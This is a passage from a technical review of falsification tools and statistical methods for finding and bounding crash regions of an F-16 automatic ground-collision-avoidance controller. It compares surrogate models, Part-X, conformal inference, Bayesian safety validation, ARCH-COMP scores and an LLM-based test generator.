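Step 4 produces a condition that an engineer can read. An invented example for the F-16 is "dive steeper than 71 degrees and bank above 48 degrees". The condition describes where failures are likely but doesn't give their cause, which could be a slow roll, a weak pull-up or something else. *Data-Driven Falsification* nevertheless calls it an explanation of the failure.

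On the F-16, the tree led to a counterexample in all ten runs, after 372 flights and 537 seconds on average. Generating the first set of flights took 470 seconds, the later search took 67 seconds, and building the tree took less than 0.2 seconds. Building the tree takes so little time that almost any reduction in flights would save time overall.

However, the number of initial flights and the number of flights per search were chosen by trial and error, aiming for the smallest numbers that still worked. The average of 372 excludes the flights used for this tuning. An engineer with a new aircraft would have to repeat the tuning or accept a less efficient search.

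The tree was also good at finding further failures. In one comparison, FlexiFal needed 400 flights to find one F-16 counterexample and 500 to find 50. If the other 49 all came from the extra 100 flights, about half of those flights crashed.

These may be 50 versions of nearly the same crash, since flights from one leaf start in similar attitudes. Nejati and colleagues discuss the same problem in driving tests. They used decision trees to guide a search for collisions between a self-parking car and a pedestrian. The search found 1,733 distinct failures, compared with 639 without the trees, but two failures counted as distinct if they differed in any input value, such as a slight change in the pedestrian's position.

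A tree can model jumps in robustness better than a smooth surrogate can, because its predictions are constant within a leaf and change abruptly between leaves. However, each split uses only one input, so a tree can only approximate a slanted edge with a staircase of small boxes, and each extra step needs more flights. The edge of the F-16's unsafe region probably slants, since a steeper dive leaves less time to roll and so lowers the largest bank angle from which the aircraft can recover.

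### Generators that propose the next test

The surrogates described so far need a separate search to find their lowest prediction. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Jarkko Peltomäki and Ivan Porres replaced that search with a second neural network. Their algorithm, OGAN, trains a discriminator, which predicts a test's robustness, and a generator, which turns random numbers into a test.

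The names come from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make realistic images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. OGAN's discriminator has a different job, because it is simply a surrogate for robustness. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run a small number of random tests and record their robustness, scaled so that zero means a violation and larger values up to 1 mean a safer result.
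2. Train a new discriminator on all the tests so far.
3. Train a new generator. Feed it random numbers, pass its tests to the discriminator, and adjust the generator's weights to bring the predicted robustness closer to zero.
4. Draw candidate tests from the generator until one has a low enough predicted robustness.
5. Run the best candidate on the original system, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

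In step 4, the algorithm raises its limit for accepting a test after each candidate. With one possible setting, the limit is 0.05 after the first candidate, 0.10 after the second and 0.14 after the third. The early limits allow only tests that the discriminator predicts will come close to failure. Raising the limit keeps the algorithm from searching forever when the generator can't produce such a test. With a set probability, the algorithm skips the generator and runs a random test, which gives it some chance of finding failures that the discriminator misses.

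When a proposed test turns out to be safe, its result corrects the discriminator where the discriminator was wrong. Peltomäki and Porres expect such a test to be more useful than a random one, which may fall where the discriminator was already accurate. They also warn that training can get stuck in local minima and that the algorithm can miss faults.

OGAN creates all the inputs for a test before the test starts, so its networks don't slow the system down during the test. This makes the algorithm suitable for tests on real flight hardware, which can't pause while a computer chooses the next command. OGAN also needs no earlier data, because it trains only on data from the tests it runs during the search.

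The paper reports that OGAN performs about as well as the best competition tools across a range of benchmarks. The F-16 flights in its tests start from 4,040 feet, so any result from them is weak evidence of how OGAN would perform from PSY-TaLiRo's starting altitude of 2,330 feet.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also use a model to propose tests, in their case a language model. It is already trained when the search starts, whereas OGAN retrains both its networks for every new test.

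### Learning equations of motion

Kötz and colleagues aim for a surrogate that is nonlinear like the real system but simple enough to write as a formula. They start with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network predicts how fast the state is changing:

ds/dt = f_known(s, u, t) + f_network(s, u, t).

The first term contains the physics the engineer already knows, and the network learns the rest. For example, an aircraft's rate of change of altitude is its airspeed times the sine of its climb angle, so the network wouldn't have to learn that. Standard numerical methods add up the changes to predict the whole trajectory.

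The second stage is symbolic regression, which tries combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sine until it finds a short formula that reproduces the network's output. Longer formulas fit the rates of change better, but they don't always predict trajectories more accurately. In one example, a formula with a complexity score of 23 produced a more accurate trajectory than one with a score of 30.

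An optimiser then searches the formula for the input signal with the lowest robustness. It needs slopes, which the "min" in robustness doesn't have at its corners, so the method uses a smooth approximation:

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)).

The approximation is always a little too low. With k = 2, the value used in the experiments, two margins of 0.2 give −0.15, which looks like a violation although both margins are positive. A larger k reduces the error but makes the corners sharper again. The tool replays each candidate on the original system, so this error only wastes experiments.

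The experiments used the competition's magnet with a neural controller. The surrogate learned the behaviour of the magnet and its controller together, without any known physics. The researchers ran ten searches for each of three requirements, allowing up to ten attempts per search. The method always falsified the first two requirements within four attempts. It falsified the third in six of ten searches, with an average of 4.8 attempts. The method did slightly better than these numbers show, because the researchers didn't count violations that occurred when the optimiser had failed to converge.

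They didn't test the F-16, and they chose the magnet partly because it was the only suitable competition benchmark without mode switching. The F-16's recovery logic does switch modes, and a smooth formula would blur the switch from rolling to pulling up. The method would also need a different search, because it holds the starting state fixed and varies the input over time, whereas the F-16 test varies the starting state instead.

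### Simplifying the system by hand

An engineer can also build a surrogate by removing the parts of a system that don't affect the requirement. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) did this for a drone that should release a parachute whenever its battery is critically low. A bug in the drone's software blocked the parachute outside a certain range of altitudes.

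The full simulation included the drone's flight physics and all its control modes, and one run took 24.7 seconds. The surrogate had two variables, battery level and altitude, and two modes, normal flight and parachute. It took less than half a second per run, so it could do about 50 runs in the time of one full simulation.

Of 200 runs on the surrogate, 80 violated the requirement. In one of these, the battery was at 10 percent and the parachute stayed closed because the drone was at 20 metres, below the permitted range of 60 to 80 metres. After a correction to the software, none of another 200 runs violated the requirement.

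This is good evidence that a small model can reproduce a known bug quickly, but weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one. Sayom and Garcia knew what triggered the bug and removed the unrelated variables. An engineer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't know which variables were safe to remove. The study also covered only one drone, one requirement and one bug. It showed agreement with the full simulation with examples, rather than by replaying all 80 failures.

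For the F-16, a comparable reduction would keep only altitude, speed, bank and dive angle, and assume that the aircraft rolls and pulls up exactly as commanded. That model could find dives that start too low for a 5-g recovery, but it would miss every crash caused by the regulators failing to deliver 5 g, and those crashes are more interesting to someone testing the controller.

A surrogate can replace only the neural controller and keep the aircraft's physics. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Synthify, a tool that replaces the neural network with a short program containing one or a few linear controllers. The program imitates the network's commands and runs faster. When a requirement has several parts, Synthify also varies which part it targets, so that it doesn't keep finding failures of the part that is easiest to violate.

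The eight control systems used to test Synthify came from earlier research and did not include the F-16. Synthify's success rate was 83.5 percent higher than PSY-TaLiRo's for the same number of attempts, and it found a violation 12.8 times faster. Both figures combine the effects of using a faster controller and choosing between requirements.

The gain from a faster controller depends on how much of the simulation time the network takes up. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural controllers took 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones. But Dawson and Fan's F-16 network is small, so simplifying it might save little. A simple linear imitation could also hide some of the neural controller's failures. These may come from odd behaviour in a small region that the controller's training didn't cover, and the imitation is likely to smooth that behaviour away.

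### What suits the F-16 test

| Surrogate | What it needs | What an engineer can read from it | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear input-output model (ARIsTEO) | Inputs and outputs from a few runs | A few coefficients | Strongly nonlinear motion |
| Koopman model (FReaK) | Sampled trajectories and a list of extra functions | The states the model can reach | Mode switches, or a poor choice of functions |
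| Neural network (FlexiFal) | Millions of samples and hours of training | Very little | Large networks and complex requirements |
| Decision tree (FlexiFal) | One robustness value for each of several hundred runs | Ranges of dangerous starting conditions | Slanted boundaries, many inputs |
| Generator and discriminator (OGAN) | Robustness values from runs during the search | Very little, but it can supply more tests | Local minima |
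| Neural differential equation and formula | A few trajectories, and known physics if available | An approximate equation of motion | Mode switches |
| Hand-simplified model | An engineer who knows which parts matter | The whole model | Failures that involve a part the engineer removed |

ARIsTEO, FReaK and FlexiFal's neural network all tried to imitate the F-16's flight, and all failed to falsify the test. The decision tree succeeded without imitating the flight. The comparison isn't exact, since ARIsTEO stopped at 300 flights and the tree needed 372 on average, but the other three plausibly failed because imitation requires learning more. A surrogate that predicts the lowest altitude from the starting angles only has to learn a function of two variables, since yaw shouldn't matter. One that imitates the flight has to learn how 16 variables change over 15 seconds, through every switch in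 the recovery logic, and small early errors can grow into large errors in altitude.

The case for modeling the aircraft's motion is stronger when a pilot or the weather acts on the aircraft throughout the flight. Four commands that can change once a second give 60 inputs over 15 seconds, and Kötz and colleagues note that surrogates that predict only robustness scale poorly as the number of inputs grows. A model of the motion uses the same equations however often the commands change.

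## Mapping the unsafe region and bounding its size

A counterexample proves that a controller can fail, but it doesn't show how much of the search box is unsafe. A crash that starts from 50 degrees of bank and a 71-degree dive could belong to a region that fills a tenth of the box or a millionth of it. An engineer would probably redesign the recovery if the region were large, but might accept a tiny one or keep the aircraft out of those attitudes. The region's size also shows whether a redesign helped, since a new controller might recover from the old counterexample but crash from many attitudes that used to be safe.

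### The 3/n rule

The simplest bound on the size needs no surrogate. Suppose the unsafe region fills a fraction p of the box, and a tool simulates n flights from independent, uniformly random points. The probability that every flight misses the region is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no flight crashes, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. With the competition's full allowance of 1,500 flights, the bound is 0.2 percent. If the unsafe region were larger than that, more than 95 percent of such series of 1,500 flights would include a crash. Khandait's random searches on the competition's F-16 requirement total 20,000 flights without a crash, which gives a bound of 0.015 percent.

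This result is a binomial confidence interval, which Coppola and Mazo (2025) recommend for such safety claims in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. The Clopper-Pearson version also works when some flights crash. These intervals hold regardless of how smooth the robustness is, how many inputs the box has, or whether the controller is a neural network. If the engineer samples starting conditions at the frequencies expected in service, 3/n bounds the failure probability per flight instead of the unsafe fraction of the box.

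The drawback is that a bound of one in a million requires three million simulated flights without a crash. On one processor, the F-16 simulation would take three days to three weeks to run them, depending on the code. A simulator that needs an hour per run would take more than 300 years.

The rule also fails when a search chooses the tests. Suppose the unsafe region fills 5 percent of the box, and a false minimum lies at the opposite end. Random sampling would put about 75 of 1,500 flights in the unsafe region. A search that starts near the false minimum could run all 1,500 flights there and find no crash. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 0.2 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. If a search begins with 100 random flights and none crashes, the engineer can apply the rule to those flights alone and claim a bound of 3 percent.

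A search that finds no unsafe conditions may still be good evidence of safety, but quantifying that evidence requires assumptions about how robustness varies between the tested points, which a surrogate model can provide.

### How Part-X divides the box

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, designed a tool that sorts the box into safe, unsafe and undecided parts. It starts with the whole box as one undecided part. The numbers below are the settings for the F-16:

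1. Make sure the part contains at least 30 simulated flights, add ten more chosen by expected improvement, and fit a Gaussian process to that part alone.
2. At thousands of points in the part, compute the predicted robustness minus 1.96 standard deviations and plus 1.96 standard deviations.
3. If even the lowest of these values is above zero, classify the part as safe. If even the highest is below zero, classify it as unsafe.
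4. Otherwise, cut the part in half along a randomly chosen input and repeat the process for each half.

The tool stops when it runs out of simulations, when it has classified everything, or when the remaining parts are too small to cut. In each round it also simulates 100 flights in parts it has already classified, with more in those where the model predicts a higher probability of a violation. The new results can make a part undecided again.

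Suppose the lowest prediction in one part is 40 feet, with a standard deviation of 30. The lower value is about −19 feet, so the part is undecided. After a cut and more flights, the standard deviation falls to 10 and the lower value rises to about 20 feet, so the part is classified as safe.

Like trust regions, the separate models limit the effect of a sudden jump in robustness. They can also fit robustness that changes quickly in one place and slowly in another.

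Part-X can estimate the unsafe volume in two ways. The cautious estimate adds up the volumes of all the unsafe and undecided parts. The more precise estimate uses the Gaussian processes to predict which points within the parts are unsafe. On the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem with several separate low areas, the cautious estimate was between 25 and 32 percent of the box, depending on the settings. The Gaussian processes gave 17.7 percent, and random sampling with 150,000 points gave 17.0 percent. That difference is several times the sampling error of the random estimate, even though the 50 repeated runs of Part-X agreed almost exactly, so close agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that an estimate is accurate.

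### Part-X on the F-16

The F-16 experiment used the stock controller, with the altitude requirement and near-vertical dives from the 2019 competition. Pedrielli and colleagues tried eight starting altitudes between 2,300 and 2,400 feet. At each, they ran Part-X 50 times, with 5,000 flights per run, and compared it with 50 random searches of the same size.

| Starting altitude | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Unsafe volume, Part-X | Unsafe volume, random | Lowest altitude Part-X found |
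|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | 0.069% | 0.068% | −38.5 ft |
| 2,338 ft | 35 | 15 | 0.00049% | 0.00023% | −0.45 ft |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 6 | 0.00042% | 0.00008% | −0.25 ft |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | 0.00033% | 0 | −0.04 ft |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.00031% | 0 | 0.06 ft |
| 2,338.6 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.00029% | 0 | 0.16 ft |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.0000004% | 0 | 11.6 ft |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 ft |

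At 2,300 feet, Part-X and random sampling agree on the unsafe region's volume, but Part-X is more precise. Its 95 percent interval is 0.067 to 0.070 percent, compared with 0.055 to 0.081 percent for random sampling. Both intervals are based on all 50 runs of 5,000 flights each, so an engineer couldn't expect the same precision from a single Part-X run.

If yaw has no effect, a region of this size extends across the whole yaw range and might cover only about 0.4 degrees of bank and 0.2 degrees of pitch, assuming it takes up the same share of the bank and pitch ranges. Part-X's map of the box shows where the region is, and Pedrielli and colleagues suggest that engineers could either keep the aircraft out of it or concentrate their debugging there.

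In the last column of the table, raising the starting altitude by 100 feet raises the lowest point by 100 feet, because the worst flight Part-X found loses about 2,338.4 feet from every start. Starts above roughly 2,338.5 feet are therefore probably safe throughout this box. Part-X still estimates an unsafe volume of about three millionths at 2,338.5 and 2,338.6 feet, but its intervals include zero, so these estimates aren't evidence of a crash.

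Pedrielli and colleagues describe the estimate at 2,338 feet as conclusive evidence of an unsafe region, but the lower bound of its interval is also zero. The 35 runs that found a crash are better evidence. These crashes are useful for comparing search tools but have little meaning for an aircraft, since the deepest one at 2,338.4 feet goes only half an inch below the ground.

The paper also calls the F-16 completely safe from 2,400 feet, where none of 250,000 random flights crashed. By the 3/n rule, this only limits the unsafe volume to at most 0.0012 percent. At 2,338.4 feet, the same number of random flights missed crashes that Part-X found. The lowest flight from 2,400 feet cleared the ground by 62 feet, which is stronger evidence that this altitude is safe.

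### How strong the Part-X guarantee is

Theorems about Part-X put an upper limit on how much of the box it misclassifies. They assume that robustness is bounded, that it is smooth within each of a set of smaller regions, that the initial flights produce a model that passes cross-validation, and that the kernel's settings are known. In practice, Part-X estimates those settings from the flights.

The theorems start from a bound for a single part. With probability at least 1 − α, the share of the part that disagrees with its classification is no more than

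δ = [ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n,

where n is the number of flights in the part and P is a probability taken from the Gaussian process. With 40 flights and an α of 0.05, δ is at least 28 percent, even without the first term. The final theorems multiply the values of 1 − δ for all the classified parts. With ten such parts, the guaranteed probability that the total error stays within the engineer's tolerance is below 4 percent. The bound also comes from a theorem about random samples, whereas Part-X chooses some of its flights by expected improvement.

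The formal guarantee is weak at the sample sizes used in the F-16 experiment, and the match with random sampling at 2,300 feet is better evidence that the method works. Both the guarantee and the comparison concern the simulator's true robustness and use uniform volume, which counts every starting attitude in the box equally.

In the journal version of *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) propose using the method to decide when testing is sufficient. Engineers would add tests until the probability of undiscovered failures is low enough. That probability is different from the unsafe volume. At 2,300 feet, the unsafe volume is only 0.069 percent, but a counterexample certainly exists.

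Part-X can also analyse tests that another tool chose, dividing the box without running new simulations. An engineer can use the result to estimate what an unsuccessful search did not cover. Khandait notes that such estimates are useful even when no test fails, because they show which parts of the box are worth searching exhaustively.

### Conformal inference

Part-X relies on the Gaussian process to report its own uncertainty correctly. Conformal inference instead measures a surrogate's error on simulations that played no part in fitting it. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, applied it to robustness:

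1. Choose a probability distribution over the starting conditions, draw m of them at random and simulate the flights.
2. Fit a surrogate to half of the flights.
3. Use the surrogate to predict the robustness of the other half, and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. Let d be the error in position (m/2 + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new flight from the same distribution, the true robustness is within d of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate can be any kind of model, but a poor one has larger errors and therefore a larger d.

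Fan and colleagues used 100 flights per region and an α of 0.05, so d is the second largest of the 50 held-out errors. If the two largest errors are 95 and 60 feet, d is 60 feet, and a predicted margin of 180 feet becomes an interval from 120 to 240 feet. A new flight's error is equally likely to take any of 51 places among the held-out errors, so the probability that it is no larger than d is 49/51, or about 96 percent.

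To classify a region, the algorithm finds the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions within it. The region is safe if the lowest prediction minus d is above zero, and unsafe if the highest prediction plus d is below zero. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the region and draws new flights in each piece.

"Safe" here means that at least 95 percent of flights from the region satisfy the requirement, so up to one in twenty may still crash. The 3/n rule gives a tighter bound of 3 percent on the crash rate if none of the same 100 flights crashes. Conformal inference also gives a range for the safety margin in feet.

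The 95 percent is also an average over all the sets of held-out flights the tool might have drawn. With 50 held-out flights, about 28 percent of these sets produce intervals that cover fewer than 95 percent of new flights. The guarantee does not apply at every point. If dives steeper than 71 degrees make up 3 percent of the draws, the interval could be wrong for all of them without violating the guarantee. Because the algorithm tries many regions and labels those whose errors are small, some "safe" labels may be due to luck.

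Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, a longer version of the same work, that the method can reach the chosen probability with any number of simulations. With fewer than 19 held-out flights, however, it can reach 95 percent only with an infinitely wide interval.

Fan and colleagues tested three F-16 tasks, all with the benchmark's non-neural controller. For the pull-up they altered its gains to produce more violations.

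| Task | Starting conditions varied | Requirement for 10 seconds | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | Altitude 500 to 65,000 ft, speed 130 to 1,200 ft/s | Angle of attack at most 35 degrees | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| 5-g pull-up | Angle of attack −10 to 0 degrees, pitch −30 to 0 degrees | Pitch rate at most 120 degrees per second | 43.5% | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Angle of attack 4.3 to 5.7 degrees, roll −5.7 to −4.3 degrees | Altitude at least zero | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |

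The level-flight result fits the earlier point about gain scheduling. Fan and colleagues attribute the stalls to using one set of gains over a huge range of speeds and altitudes.

For ground-collision avoidance, the 96.1 percent is the share of the box marked unsafe, not the share of flights that crash. When a region became too small to split, the researchers marked it unsafe if they found a single counterexample in it, even if most of its flights were safe. This makes the method cautious, but too coarse for this task to show where the aircraft crashes. The researchers acknowledge that this map matches dense sampling of the box less well than their other maps. Robustness rose and fell repeatedly across the box, and they expect more simulations per region or a different surrogate to help.

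Conformal inference measures the surrogate's errors against real simulations, so its guarantee covers the simulator and not just the surrogate. The guarantee holds for the distribution the engineer chose in step 1.

Coppola and Mazo warn against a related method that records each held-out flight only as safe or crashed. The method then predicts either "safe" or "safe or crashed", and the second prediction is always correct. Suppose 30 percent of flights crash, and an engineer wants a prediction that covers at least 80 percent of new flights. With two held-out flights and one possible setting, the method predicts "safe" unless both crash. "Safe" covers only 70 percent of new flights, so the method succeeds only when it predicts "safe or crashed", which happens 9 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem behind the method, which guarantees success at least 4 percent of the time.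 But an engineer who took "safe" to mean a crash probability below 20 percent would be wrong. Coppola and Mazo found this mistake in three papers from 2024, including work on neural-network controllers. Their criticism isn't aimed at Fan and colleagues' method, which uses the robustness values themselves.

### Bayesian safety validation

The unsafe volume gives common and very rare attitudes equal weight. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the probability of failure in service. It uses an operational model p(x), which gives the likelihood of each condition x in service. Each test only has to return pass or fail, and a Gaussian process fitted to the results predicts the failure probability m(x) with an uncertainty s(x).

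In each round t, the method runs three tests, one from each of these rules:

- **Exploration** picks the point with the largest s(x) p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant. It looks for uncertain conditions that are also likely.
- **Boundary refinement** picks the point with the largest [m(x)(1 − m(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] p(x)^(1/αt). The product m(1 − m) is largest where the model gives failure a probability of one half, which is the predicted edge of the unsafe region.
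- **Failure sampling** draws a random point from the predicted unsafe region, favouring conditions that are likely in service.

The exponent 1/αt shrinks as the rounds go on, so exploration and boundary refinement start with likely conditions and later spread to the whole box. Finally, the method covers the box with a grid of points and computes

P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ),

where g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure at xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a grid has three points with likelihoods of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the least likely one fails. The failure probability is then 1 percent, although a third of the grid is unsafe.

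Moss and colleagues compared combinations of the rules on a problem with two separate unsafe squares, using 90 tests each time. Using all three rules gave an average error of 3.6 percent in the failure probability. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94 percent because it tends to keep testing around one region. Exploration alone had an error of only 4.4 percent, but just 4 percent of its tests were failures, compared with 30 percent with all three rules. The other rules therefore matter mostly to an engineer who also wants many failures to study.

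The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work. A flight simulator produced the images, and the method varied the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The operational model gave the highest probability to slopes near 3 degrees and short distances. A failure meant the network did not find the runway.

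The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, a rate about 100 times the 0.58 percent failure probability estimated for service. That estimate settled after just over 400 tests. If the 999 tests had been drawn at random from the operational model, about six would have failed, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure probability would have run from about 0.2 to 1.3 percent.

That interval is wide, but it holds for the simulated system whatever the shape of the unsafe region. The 0.58 percent figure has no such guarantee because it comes from the surrogate's map, and any failure region that the 999 tests missed adds nothing to it. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1 percent after 999 tests, but those problems and the runway test all had only two inputs. The grid had 500 points per input, so a third input would increase it from 250,000 points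 to 125 million.

The runway test also wasn't closed-loop. The network processed single images and didn't steer the aircraft, so missing the runway in one image doesn't necessarily mean a failed landing. Dawson and Fan did sample failures in a closed loop, with their neural controller flying the F-16.

### From the chosen distribution to the real aircraft

Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate depends largely on the operational model and suggest learning that model from recorded flights. They also propose checking the simulator by flying some of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results.

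*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a guarantee that allows for differences between simulation and reality. The method fits a surrogate to simulated trajectories, computes the states the surrogate can reach, and uses a robust form of conformal inference to find a set that should contain the real system's states with a chosen probability. An engineer still has to decide how large a difference to allow for, and can't determine this by running more simulations.

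On the F-16, the difference between the simulation and the real aircraft could easily outweigh the statistical uncertainty. The simulation leaves out control-surface delays. In a near-vertical dive at 540 feet per second, a delay of little more than a tenth of a second would use up the 62-foot ground clearance in the run that starts at 2,400 feet.

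## How the tools perform on the F-16 test

Each ARCH-COMP team runs its own tool ten times on every requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the counterexamples it found. Khandait and colleagues then list each tool's falsification rate (successful runs out of ten) and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful runs. A tool that finds a crash after 20 simulations in one run and nothing in the other nine has a mean of 20, so means are comparable only between tools with the same falsification rate.

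All the F-16 scores below are for the stock controller.

### The 2025 and 2026 scores

| Tool | How it chooses flights | 2025: rate, mean (median) | 2026: rate, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with a hand-written guide | 10 of 10, 171.9 (158) | 10 of 10, 147.0 (141) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | Did not enter | 10 of 10, 45.9 (33) |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree | 10 of 10, 388.5 (375.5) | 10 of 10, 388.5 (375.5) |
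| FReaK | Koopman surrogate | 10 of 10, 1.0 (1) | Did not enter |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 10 of 10, 123.0 (125) | 10 of 10, 123.0 (125) |
| Part-X | Gaussian processes on a divided box | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Uniform random search | Chance | Not run | Not run |

Matching the scores to ATheNA, CRLFal and FlexiFal requires some inference. The score of 388.5 fits FlexiFal, whose paper reports an average of 372 flights. The score of 45.9 fits CRLFal, because the other candidate, FalCAuN, has no settings for the F-16. The remaining score fits ATheNA, which has a guide written for this test.

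Scores that repeat from one year to the next add no new evidence. The ConBO-LS team submitted no new results in 2026, and its score of 123.0 dates from 2024 or earlier. FlexiFal's numbers are also identical in both years.

CRLFal, the only new entry, trains a network to choose inputs step by step during a simulation. Its main idea is to reward each step according to how much it contributed to a violation. The F-16 takes no inputs after the start, so the network presumably makes a single choice per flight and gains little from step-by-step rewards. Its team allowed only 100 flights per run, and all ten runs succeeded within that limit.

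*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements on which nobody ran random search, including the F-16's. A later paper by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gives random search a falsification rate of 0 on all four. The 0 for the F-16 is almost certainly a misreading of a blank cell, but it may still be correct, since none of Khandait's 20,000 random flights crashed.

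### Earlier years and warm-up flights

*ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the limit of 1,500 simulations. That year ATheNA found a crash in all ten runs, after about 151 simulations on average. The other F-16 entry, probably the generator-and-discriminator algorithm OGAN, found a crash in seven of ten runs, after 612.1 simulations on average. Counting the three failed runs at the full 1,500 simulations would raise that average to about 880.

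Six tools falsified the F-16 requirement the next year, all in ten runs out of ten, according to Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*. ATheNA, ConBO-LS and FReaK were among them. The other three haven't competed since:

- Moonlight used TuRBO, the trust-region form of Bayesian optimisation, and needed 21 flights on average.
- EXAM-Net trained one network to predict robustness and another to change random tests into more dangerous ones. It needed 70.5.
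- OD used a diffusion model, a kind of network better known for turning noise into images, to turn noise into tests. It needed 111.5.

Some of these tools start with a fixed number of random flights to collect data before any guided search. These flights account for much of the tools' scores.

| Tool | Random flights at the start | Mean flights to a crash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM-Net | 40 | 70.5 | 30.5 |
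| OD | 50 | 111.5 | 61.5 |
| ConBO-LS | 100 | 123.0 | 23.0 |

If none of the warm-up flights crashed, ConBO-LS needed the fewest guided flights of the three tools, although it has the worst score. A shorter warm-up might have improved its score but would have given its surrogate less data to learn from. A gap of 50 flights between two tools on this test may therefore come from the warm-up length, which was chosen in advance for all the benchmarks.

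### LLM-Falsifier

The tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built, LLM-Falsifier, uses a language model to propose each flight:

1. The tool writes a prompt with the requirement in STL, the name and range of each input, and the name of the output that the requirement restricts.
2. The language model replies with one set of input values, which for the F-16 are the starting angles.
3. The simulator runs the flight. The monitor computes its robustness and its critical time, which on the F-16 is when the aircraft is lowest.
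4. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the tool adds the flight to the prompt, with its robustness, a few altitudes along the way and the altitude at the critical time, and returns to step 2. The prompt keeps the ten most recent flights.

The first prompt contains no past flights, so the first proposal depends only on the problem description. The tool can read input names from models in Simulink, a MATLAB simulation program, but its F-16 model is in Python, so the researchers typed the names in by hand.

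With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at a high reasoning setting, LLM-Falsifier found an F-16 crash on its first flight in all ten runs, equaling FReaK's 2025 score. LLM-Falsifier did not enter the competition, but it matched or beat the best 2025 tool on 14 of 21 requirements taken from it. GLLMPro, a similar tool that entered in 2026, has no F-16 result.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the tool's success to the language model's ability to use the meanings of words such as "throttle" and "speed". It can infer that full throttle makes a car go fast, whereas a numerical search has to discover this by trial and error. To test this explanation, they ran a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with four versions of the prompt. It found a crash in all ten runs with each version.

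| What the prompt contains | Mean flights to an F-16 crash |
|---|---|
| Numbered inputs with their ranges, and the robustness of past flights | 3.3 |
| The same, plus the requirement and the names of inputs and outputs | 4.1 |
| The same, plus altitudes during past flights | 1.9 |
| The same, plus the critical time | 3.2 |

The names made a large difference when the test was a speed limit for a car. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten runs without them, but needed only 1.4 simulations on average and never failed when it had the names and the requirement. The names made no clear difference on the F-16. The model found a crash in about three simulated flights without any sign that the numbers described an aircraft, and it did no better with the full prompt.

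### Do the crashes sit in a corner?

The most likely explanation is that the F-16's failures lie near a corner of the search box, where a tool that tries extreme values will soon find them. None of the competition reports maps the unsafe region, but several results support this inference.

The steepest, most heavily banked dives leave the least room to recover, whatever the heading. ATheNA's developers studied the model and wrote a formula that favours a high initial roll and a low initial pitch and leaves out yaw.

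If that is right, the ablation result is close to what blind guessing at corners would produce. A box with three inputs has eight corners. Two of them combine the steepest dive with the largest bank, one at each end of the yaw range, and both should crash. A searcher that tried the corners in random order, without repeating any, would need

(8 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 3 flights

on average to reach one of the two. The smaller model needed 3.3 without names. Over ten runs, the average for blind guessing would usually fall between 1.9 and 4.1, and the four prompts' results cover exactly that range. The differences between the prompts could therefore be chance.

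A large unsafe region would also explain a score of about three flights, because almost any search would then succeed, but ConBO-LS's results are evidence against this. Its median of 125 means at least five of its ten runs got through the 100 random warm-up flights without a crash, which would be unlikely if more than about 1.5 percent of the box were unsafe. LLM-Falsifier appears to use the same public F-16 code as ConBO-LS, so the comparison should be fair.

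Khandait's random searches suggest a much smaller region still, with an unsafe share of at most 0.015 percent if they used the same starting altitude. A region of that size spanning the full yaw range would extend only about 0.2 degrees in bank and 0.1 degrees in pitch from the corner. About one random flight in 6,700 would start inside it, while a search that tested the exact corner would find it immediately.

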